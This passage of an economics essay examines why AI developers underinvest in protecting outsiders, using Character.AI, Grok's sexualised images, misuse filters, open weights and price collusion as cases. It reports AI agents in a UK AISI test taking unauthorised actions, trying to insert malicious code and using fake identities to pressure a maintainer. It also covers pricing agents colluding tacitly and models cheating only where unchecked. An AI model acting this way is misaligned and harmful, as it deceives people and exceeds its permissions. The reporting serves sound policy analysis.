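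Collina and colleagues checked their condition against survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A mix of the models' answers came fairly close to each group's answers, and adding more models brought it closer. This suggests that models differ enough in the opinions they express for competition to help, but it provides little evidence about whether the companies behind them differ in how they make money.

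### The decline of Character.AI

Character.AI, one of the apps in the audit, lets people talk to characters that other users have created. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users and was earning about $30 million a year, mostly from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company was looking for a buyer or new investors as the cost of running its models rose.

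By then the company also faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators. The company settled several of the suits in 2026, but in January of that year the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed another, alleging that the product encouraged "psychological manipulation" among other harms.

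Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its court filing says that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", contributed to its shortage of cash (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The company therefore cited litigation as one cause, but it might have failed without the lawsuits.

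In December a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company announcement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is roughly what the app had been earning in a year. Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. The app is to keep running under its new owner. State regulators were still objecting before a court hearing later that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two attorneys general had tried to block the sale because it would hand over sensitive chats, including children's.

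The bankruptcy does not show that customers punished manipulation. In its filing, the company blamed costs, legal claims and regulators, and the families' lawsuits concerned far graver harm than a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Character.AI also answered farewells with manipulation less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie did. The legal pressure came from bereaved families and state officials, who could identify a victim and a company to sue, while a user who merely stays up ten minutes too late has no such case.

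## Who pays for resistance to misuse?

The developer pays for misuse resistance, a system's ability to avoid helping users who want to harm others, but it mostly protects people with no connection to the developer, like the woman whose former partner asks the furniture chatbot to find her address. These people may not know which company to sue, whereas the families who sued Character.AI knew because their children had used its app.

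### What it costs and what comes back

Part of the cost is computing. Besides training a model to refuse, developers run filters, which are smaller programs that check conversations for dangerous content. Developers also lose business because filters block some harmless requests. A chemistry student may switch to a competitor if the chatbot mistakes her for a poisoner. Correct refusals can lose sales too, since a person seeking help with stalking may be a paying customer.

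A firm that spends on resistance to misuse mostly gets protection from losses in return. SpaceX had bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, so it had to describe these losses in a filing for investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes its warning that Grok's more permissive features could bring lawsuits, "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash" and limits on distribution. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a warning that inquiries into sexualised images could also make the company lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Companies list remote risks in such filings as well as likely ones, so the warnings show how a firm could lose money but not how much it expects to lose.

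Business buyers may also press developers for models that resist misuse. The furniture retailer doesn't want news coverage of its chatbot helping a stalker, so it might pay more for a model that refuses. But it would be paying to avoid embarrassment, which depends on whether the press finds out, not on how badly the woman is hurt. Liability, insurance and laws such as the US Take It Down Act can make the firm bear more of her loss.

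### When research makes a filter cheap

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for how much computing the company's filters use and how often they wrongly refuse requests. The filters mainly screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. The first version cut the share of attempts that got past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but it was expensive to run. A new version, from January 2026, protects better and is far cheaper to run.

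| | First version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

Most of the saving came from checking conversations in two stages. As a model processes a request, it computes internal values that indicate whether the content is harmful, and a simple probe can read them with almost no extra computation. The probe screens every conversation and sends those it flags to a larger filter, which reads the question and the answer together. Because a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, Anthropic can set the probe to flag conversations even on weak evidence.

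Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing, answers 10 billion harmless queries a year, and loses 5 cents of business each time it wrongly refuses one. A filter would prevent $100 million of harm a year. The developer would have borne $3 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost contracts, so its capture share is 3%.

At the first version's rates, the filter costs $23.7 million in computing and $1.9 million in lost business. The developer doesn't install it, although society would be $74.4 million better off if it did. At the new rates, the total cost is $1.25 million, so the developer installs the filter to save $3 million. Without the research, a law would have had to raise the developer's capture share to about 26% to get the developer to install it.

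In the square-root model, the firm still provided the same small fraction of the ideal amount when a safeguard became cheaper. A filter is more like a single purchase. The developer buys all of it once it costs less than the expected return. Any remaining shortfall is in further improvements.

Cheap filters don't make incentives unnecessary, though, because incentives to run filters also encourage research into cheaper ones. A developer that already runs the first version has a good reason to invent the second, since switching would save it over $24 million a year, while a developer that runs no filter would save nothing. Once one company publishes a cheap method, its rivals can copy it, so the research is close to a public good and sensible for governments to fund.

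Lowering a filter's computing costs helps only when the requests it blocks are worth little to the developer. Few honest customers ask for anything resembling a chemical weapon, so refusing such requests loses almost no sales. If many customers want what a filter blocks, the developer loses many sales however little computing the filter uses.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok was one such case. At the time, xAI owned both Grok and the social network X, so one company developed the model, deployed it and distributed its output. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly.

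In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who controls the company behind Grok, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

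The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children. The estimate includes more than 23,000 images of children, based on 101 in the sample. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear, so its figures cover more than nudity.

Sexualised fakes existed before Grok, but on a smaller scale. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour from Grok's account over one day. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Oh also found that 85% of the account's images were sexualised, so even a free filter would have removed most of what people were using the feature for.

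That use was valuable to the company. On 6 January, X's head of product said that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. xAI had also advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. This selling point is worth more when rivals are careful, because the people they turn away have fewer alternatives. The rivals' restraint also does little to protect a victim if one popular chatbot will still alter her photograph.

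The company seems to have spent very little on prevention. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### Did customers leave?

Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, according to the research firm Apptopia, cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash*. The January shares of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so the figures seem to leave out other chatbots.

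Grok's share had been only 1.9% in January 2025, so it grew by about 1.1 percentage points a month before the scandal and by 3.8 points in the month of the scandal. The images may have attracted users, but X was also promoting Grok on its navigation bar and bundling it with some paid subscriptions. One analyst suspected that promotion on X was the main reason for the growth. The data aren't enough to separate these causes, but they show that Grok gained ground on its two main rivals when the publicity was at its worst.

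International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Grok's growth had largely stalled by December 2026. Some users may have left because of the images, but rivals also had eleven months to improve.

The scandal didn't deter at least one large institutional buyer, the US government. Shortly after it broke, the Pentagon announced that it would use Grok on both classified and unclassified networks (Branch 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). The Department of Energy was also trying Grok at a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons safety. Branch, who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, suggests that political influence played a part. If so, the government's choice is a poor guide to how private companies would choose. There is little evidence about those companies either way.

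### Restrictions and regulators

X restricted Grok twice in January 2026. The dates below come from Conger and colleagues, Nolan, RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) and *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's media regulator.

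| January 2026 | Governments and regulators | X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain its actions | |
| 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Limits image creation to paying users |
| 10–11 | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| By 15 | California is investigating | Restricts images of real people in revealing clothing |

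Both restrictions came within days of government action, but victims and journalists were complaining at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which pressure worked. The details of the restrictions are better evidence. Limiting image creation to paying users greatly reduced the number of images and, in theory, made offenders easier to identify. But Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

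The mid-January restriction followed legal boundaries closely. X said Grok's public account would no longer accept requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images on X in places where the images are illegal. Neither change covered Grok's separate app or website, and Reuters found in February that the chatbot still produced sexualised images of real people. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that UK law limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots.

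X may have dealt with public posts first because they did the most damage. But if it had been responding mainly to customers' disgust, it would have had little reason to vary the rules by country. In a separate case, when Ofcom found a gap in X's age checks for pornography, X fixed it immediately.

Penalties have been slower. In March, a Dutch court prohibited xAI and Grok from producing sexual images that undress people without their permission, and threatened fines of €100,000 a day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the fines are capped at €10 million, which xAI would reach after 100 days. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February valued xAI at $250 billion.

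Ofcom had reached no provisional finding by mid-October. The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), which was still unresolved in early December. Vergnolle points out that X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act never assessed Grok. The European Union fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for earlier breaches, including deceptive blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

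Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies in November under consumer protection law, and Virginia asked for $2,500 for each wilful violation. SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused Grok and that they should be prosecuted. In July, the company sued a South Carolina man over his alleged use of Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Also in July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

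These cases will help decide whether users or the developer should pay. Punishing users may deter some, but it gives the developer no reason to build a filter. The developer is also much easier to find than thousands of people using temporary accounts.

New laws target the tools directly. Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes remains in force while xAI challenges it (Nieuws.nl, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*, 2026). An EU ban on apps that undress people took effect in December and carries fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

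*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that the company set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images. Moneywise puts the figure at about $530 million, which also covers other matters, such as an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of children's data. Even if the whole amount were for the images, it would come to less than $180 for each of the 3 million images the Center estimated. Many of the people shown would probably have paid more than that to prevent one image. Legal pressure therefore gave the company a reason to protect strangers when its customers gave it little, but that reason was probably weaker than the harm justified.

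### Models that anyone can download

X could restrict Grok within days because the company ran the model itself. A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computers, where the developer can't see the requests, ban a user or add a filter. Users can leave out filters that came with the model or weaken its refusals with further training. Once one person has removed the safeguards, others can use the altered copy.

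A developer's capture share falls when it releases a model's weights. The developer earns no fee from the copies and loses no customer when somebody misuses one, and victims may struggle to trace the harm to the developer. The share can still be above zero, because the developer may care about its reputation or sell access to a version it runs itself.

A safeguard's total benefit also falls, because it stops only people who can't or won't remove it. Making the developer liable would therefore improve safeguards less than it would for a model that the developer runs. The developer might respond by keeping the weights private. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may be harder to undo than a trained refusal.

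Defenders of open release reply that it also has public benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine how it works, and a small firm can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. A freely released model is close to a public good. Its developer collects only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too few open models for the same reason they supply too little misuse resistance.

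Suppose releasing a model would bring other people $50 million in benefits, cause $30 million in harm and earn the developer $5 million. Society would gain $25 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $25 million by releasing the model, so it would keep it private. A developer that paid for none of the harm would release the model, but it would also do so if the harm were $80 million and society lost $25 million.

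These figures should include only what the release adds to the models people can already download. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, another may add little harm but also little benefit. Much of the disagreement over a particular release is therefore about how far it goes beyond existing models.

The Grok episode also suggests that, for some harms, distribution matters more than access to a model. Other tools could already make sexualised fakes, but they were harder to use and weren't part of a large social network. When harm depends on an audience, regulators can act against the platform even if they can't control every copy of the model. That doesn't work when one person with a private copy could do great damage, so the case for withholding weights is strongest for models that would substantially help someone build a weapon.

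## Who bears harms that are spread over everyone?

A woman who finds that Grok has edited a photograph to undress her knows what happened and which company to blame. But if thousands of companies let chatbots write their advertisements and advertising becomes more monotonous, every reader loses a little and none could say which company caused the loss.

Some ecosystem-level harms, like this one, erode a resource that many people share, such as the variety of a country's writing. In others, several companies each add to a small chance of catastrophe. Both kinds have many contributors and no obvious plaintiff, and a company that holds back receives almost none of the benefit. If 1,000 equally large firms rely on a resource, one that prevents $1,000 of damage to it saves itself $1. Its capture share is 0.1%, and under the square-root model it would make a millionth of the ideal effort.

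The evidence that erosion does much harm is mixed, however, and some of the same behaviour also brings real benefits.

### More uniform writing and ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word.

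But any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary.

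Experiments that compare people with and without AI help are more informative about the public's loss. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI help produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The effect is large, but it comes from only six measurements, and the confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes, readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike, so individual writers benefited while readers as a group got less variety.

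The writer bears some of that loss. A furniture retailer whose slogan matches its rival's has wasted its money, so it has a reason to ask for something original. A student writing an essay has less reason to care what other students hand in. Since writing a better prompt takes little effort, variety should survive best where users benefit from standing out. Elsewhere, users may not realise that thousands of others received much the same answer.

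### Fewer public answers

A programmer who asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, leaves a record that others can find. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets her answer sooner, but nobody else sees it. AI developers also train models on such sites, so fewer public answers today could mean worse chatbots later.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. The quality of posts did not change significantly,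 which suggests that the site lost good questions as well as bad ones.

The effect on Wikipedia seems smaller. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write with articles that did not. Editing and readership fell more for the similar articles, but mainly among new and popular ones. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that activity fell on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming communities, where people may also come to socialize.

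Fewer posts do not necessarily make the public worse off. Suppose asking a chatbot saves the programmer an hour, while a public answer would have saved 200 later readers a minute each. Without a chatbot of their own, those readers would lose 200 minutes in total, more than the 60 she gains, but they may lose nothing if they can ask one too. The loss is most serious for new problems, such as a fault in software released last week, because no model has been trained on the answer yet.

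AI companies bear part of this loss because they need fresh human knowledge. OpenAI has partnered with Stack Overflow to bring the site's material into ChatGPT. Such deals can support a site, but paying its owner gives the volunteers who answer questions no new reason to do so.

### Prices that stay high

Two petrol stations on the same street can both charge high prices without discussing it, because each expects that a price cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would behave the same way. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each could see both prices and its own sales, but they could not send each other messages. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they cooperate.

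The agents consistently charged more than competing firms would. The original experiments used GPT-4. A repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 gave an average price of 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then raised their prices, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause.

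Firms profit from this harm. If both firms charged 1.79 throughout, the study's demand formula implies customers would lose about $1.39 for each extra dollar the firms earned. The firms' joint capture share for charging the competitive price would be about −2.6. Each customer loses little, and competition law is poorly suited to the problem because nobody made an agreement. The firms may not know what their agents are doing, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

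Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the effect often shrinks when the agents differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and made some patient and others short-sighted by changing how far ahead each was told to maximise profits.

| Agents setting prices | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar patient agents | 22% |
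| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that the danger is greatest where a few sellers use similar agents, but differences between agents do not always help. The smaller model followed the larger one's prices, and Fish and colleagues still found high prices when two agents had different instructions. Both studies are laboratory experiments, because firms began using language models to set prices so recently that there is little market data. Assad and colleagues found that older pricing algorithms raised German petrol stations' margins only when all the local competitors used them, which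 fits the idea that similarity matters.

### When every firm makes the same mistake

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a good applicant is one in a thousand. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in ten. No employer makes more mistakes by using the shared model, so none has a reason to switch, but more good applicants are rejected by all three. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed that a scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it.

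Buying from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

That probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared a source, because they would miss every outcome by the same amount in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly points out that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than expected by chance, without depending on each other. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw, although a firm that wants a second opinion should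 still worry that both models will miss the same unexpected event.

Shared models also have advantages. Peng and Garg found that using the same evaluation can help applicants find a suitable match, although it makes outcomes more variable for some. A developer can also repair a fault once for all its customers. A shared model is therefore most worrying where failures do more damage all at once than spread over time, as when every bank tries to sell the same asset on the same day.

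### The burden on volunteers

Many shared resources depend on volunteers, whose time AI agents can use up. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious one, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source software project. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

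AISI knows of no real-world harm from the incident. It had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents behave this way. But a maintainer who has to check whether contributors are real has less time to improve the software, and everyone who uses it loses a little as a result.

AI can also weaken a volunteer community without being used to attack anyone. Hobbyists around the website decomp.dev used to spend years reconstructing the source code of video games from the finished programs. AI agents can now do much of this work. In October 2026 the site announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. People who want the reconstructed games probably benefit from the faster work. But the hobbyists lose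 a shared project, and counting finished games would miss that loss.

### Which agents survive when they trade with one another?

As agents deal more with other agents, they could protect shared resources by refusing to cooperate with those that cause harm. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) used a farming game to study whether this would work. AI agents grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expanding its farm. Generous agents expand more slowly, so selfish ones tend to replace them.

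An agent that only shares therefore loses out. An agent that also refuses to trade with selfish partners does better, but agents that share and refuse no one can gradually replace it, because it has no reason to refuse them. Once few agents refuse selfish partners, selfishness spreads again. Chassang's "norm enforcers" prevent this by also refusing partners who are not selective enough about their own trades.

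Norm enforcers can defeat a few selfish newcomers but not a large group. Let u be the fraction of selfish agents, and suppose that the norm enforcers share half their beer and the two types never trade with each other. A selfish agent finds a partner with probability u and invests everything it makes. A norm enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half. The selfish agents grow faster when

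u > (1 − u)/2, which means u > 1/3

If a run of bad luck makes a third of the population selfish, the rest can therefore become selfish too. "Pragmatic" norm enforcers avoid this by sharing and enforcing their rules fully only when enough others do, and relaxing the rules when outnumbered.

Chassang tested these ideas with 100 farms run by an OpenAI model. Each farm had a short written constitution, which the agents revised over 100 rounds. The table shows averages from ten runs for each type of starting constitution. Alignment here means the share of beer that goes to humans.

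| Starting constitution | Alignment | Beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Rejects partners who do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement reduces production, because less beer gets made each time an agent rejects a trade. Humans got a larger share of the beer from norm enforcers than from agents that rejected only non-sharers, but hardly any more beer in total. Pragmatic enforcement did best, yet sharing still declined over time. The constitutions all slowed the loss of alignment, but none prevented it.

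The agents in this game could read their partners' constitutions, which real agents usually cannot do. A rule against trading with bad agents is useless if nobody can recognise them. Chassang therefore suggests training agents to detect bad behaviour, preserve the evidence and report it clearly to humans or other agents. No central monitor can watch every exchange, but the agents taking part see many of them. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent saw on a shared message board that others were breaking into the company's machines. It called this "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. An agent that also reports an attack promptly might help someone stop it.

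Reporting is itself a public good, though. The firm that owns the agent pays for the extra computing and may lose a trading partner, while everyone else gets the warning. The approach also depends on many independent agents needing one another. If one company's agents could do everything themselves, refusing to trade with them would have no effect.

### A firm can lose only what it has

Even with perfect detection, a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe it causes. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion causes $50 trillion of harm, and a court orders it to pay for everything. The most it can lose is its entire value, which is 3.5% of the harm. Legal scholars call such a firm judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter it because it could not pay the full damages.

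The effect on safety spending is large. Suppose a $20 billion precaution would reduce the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $250 billion to society, but the developer will not buy it because its own expected loss would fall by only $8.75 billion. With a capture share of 3.5%, the square-root model predicts that the developer will make about 0.12% of the ideal effort.

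The calculation overstates the developer's incentive to prevent the disaster, because it assumes that victims survive, that courts still function and that someone can prove which company was responsible. The owners of a start-up worth $5 billion would bear only 0.01% of the harm from the same disaster, so strict liability could push the riskiest work towards firms with little to lose. Several developers may also contribute to the same danger, and each then treats most of the risk as beyond its control, like the investors in Pinter's model.

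### Would developers risk their own lives?

A natural objection is that the worst disasters would kill the developers too. Fear of their own death gives them a reason for caution that does not depend on the courts or the company's wealth.

But it's a much weaker reason than society's. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That comes to $1 billion for a developer with 10,000 staff and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Even if the company fully counted every employee's life in its decisions, it would consider only about 0.003% of the American lives at risk.

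Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose two developers can each be careful or race ahead. The chance that everyone dies is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. Each developer values its staff's lives at $100 billion. The market is worth $10 billion. The developers split it if they move at the same speed, and otherwise the faster one gets all of it. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected loss of its staff's lives.

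| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | −6 |
| Developer races | 4 | −5 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up with −5 each, although both would have had 3 if they had been careful. Neither is indifferent to death, but racing brings a developer $5 billion more of the market, while the four percentage points of risk it adds cost that developer only $4 billion.

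The objection succeeds if the risks are high enough. If all three probabilities doubled, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. But both developers would have to agree that the risk was that high. If one still believed the lower figures, it would race, and its choice could determine much of the risk to everyone, because its rival's caution alone would not reduce the danger as much as caution by both.

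Some developers may also believe that they are safer than their rivals and that winning the race would reduce the danger. If one of them is right, its decision to race could be good for society. But they cannot all be the safest, and each has a financial reason to believe that it is.

### How much safety would be worth buying?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. In the baseline, that risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones counts only the lives of people alive today.

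On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The high value of life explains most of this, since avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the GDP per person of $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a death rate of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in response.

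The result depends heavily on how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it.

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

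Jones then ran ten million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In the baseline, Jones's approximation gives a return of about $3 on that first dollar. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, the return would fall to 60 cents and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

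The effectiveness figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given sum would remove. The assumed risk is also uncertain, but it is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When Jones allowed for risks of up to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, also concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without giving special weight to the distant future.

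Spending even 1% of GDP on safety work would cost about $850 per American each year, which few people would pay voluntarily when they could free-ride. Jones concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. The right amount to spend is much less certain. Better evidence on which safety work reduces risk could keep society from spending far too little, or from spending a great deal on work that achieves nothing.

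## Will firms supply the public properties anyway?

The prediction that markets neglect public properties depends on two assumptions. The first is that protecting outsiders takes separate work, which a firm can skip. If it takes no separate work, customers may be paying for everyone's safety without knowing it. The second is that firms care only about profit. If they also care about other things, they may pay for outsiders' safety themselves.

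### Safety as a by-product

Alignment work is often what economists call joint production, where one activity yields two outputs, as raising sheep yields both wool and mutton. Guest and colleagues point out that developers train models on human ratings both to make them better at summarising text and to make them decline harmful requests.

Some people who write about AI safety think joint production could be enough. Their thesis, called "alignment by default market", is that companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will solve alignment along the way, without special coordination or regulation. The writer who set it out guessed that ordinary training methods had a 15% chance of being enough by themselves, then added 30% for market incentives and 20% for familiar government tools such as liability law, leaving 35% for something more unusual. These are one person's guesses, but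 they give the thesis a 45% chance, so even someone who takes it seriously can think it more likely to fail than to succeed.

A related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to raise its profits within three to twelve months. An alignment tax helps with alignment but lowers profits over the same period. One proposed windfall is a research assistant that splits a literature review into small steps that a person can check. Scientists will pay for this because their reputations depend on the results, and the small steps also make the system easier to oversee. But companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and a start-up that finds one has a reason to keep it secret.

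A public benefit comes free as a by-product only if the firm has no cheaper way to make the main product without it. Suppose customers would pay a developer $15 million more for a model that stopped cheating on their work. Thorough training costs $10 million, stops the cheating everywhere and spares outsiders $50 million of harm. A patch costs $4 million and stops cheating only on the tasks that customers check, which does nothing for outsiders. Thorough training would earn the developer $5 million, so the developer would choose it if there were no alternative. But the patch would earn $11 million, so the developer chooses the patch.

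The case for joint production therefore depends on how easily developers can separate what customers want from what protects everyone else.

### Bad traits that spread

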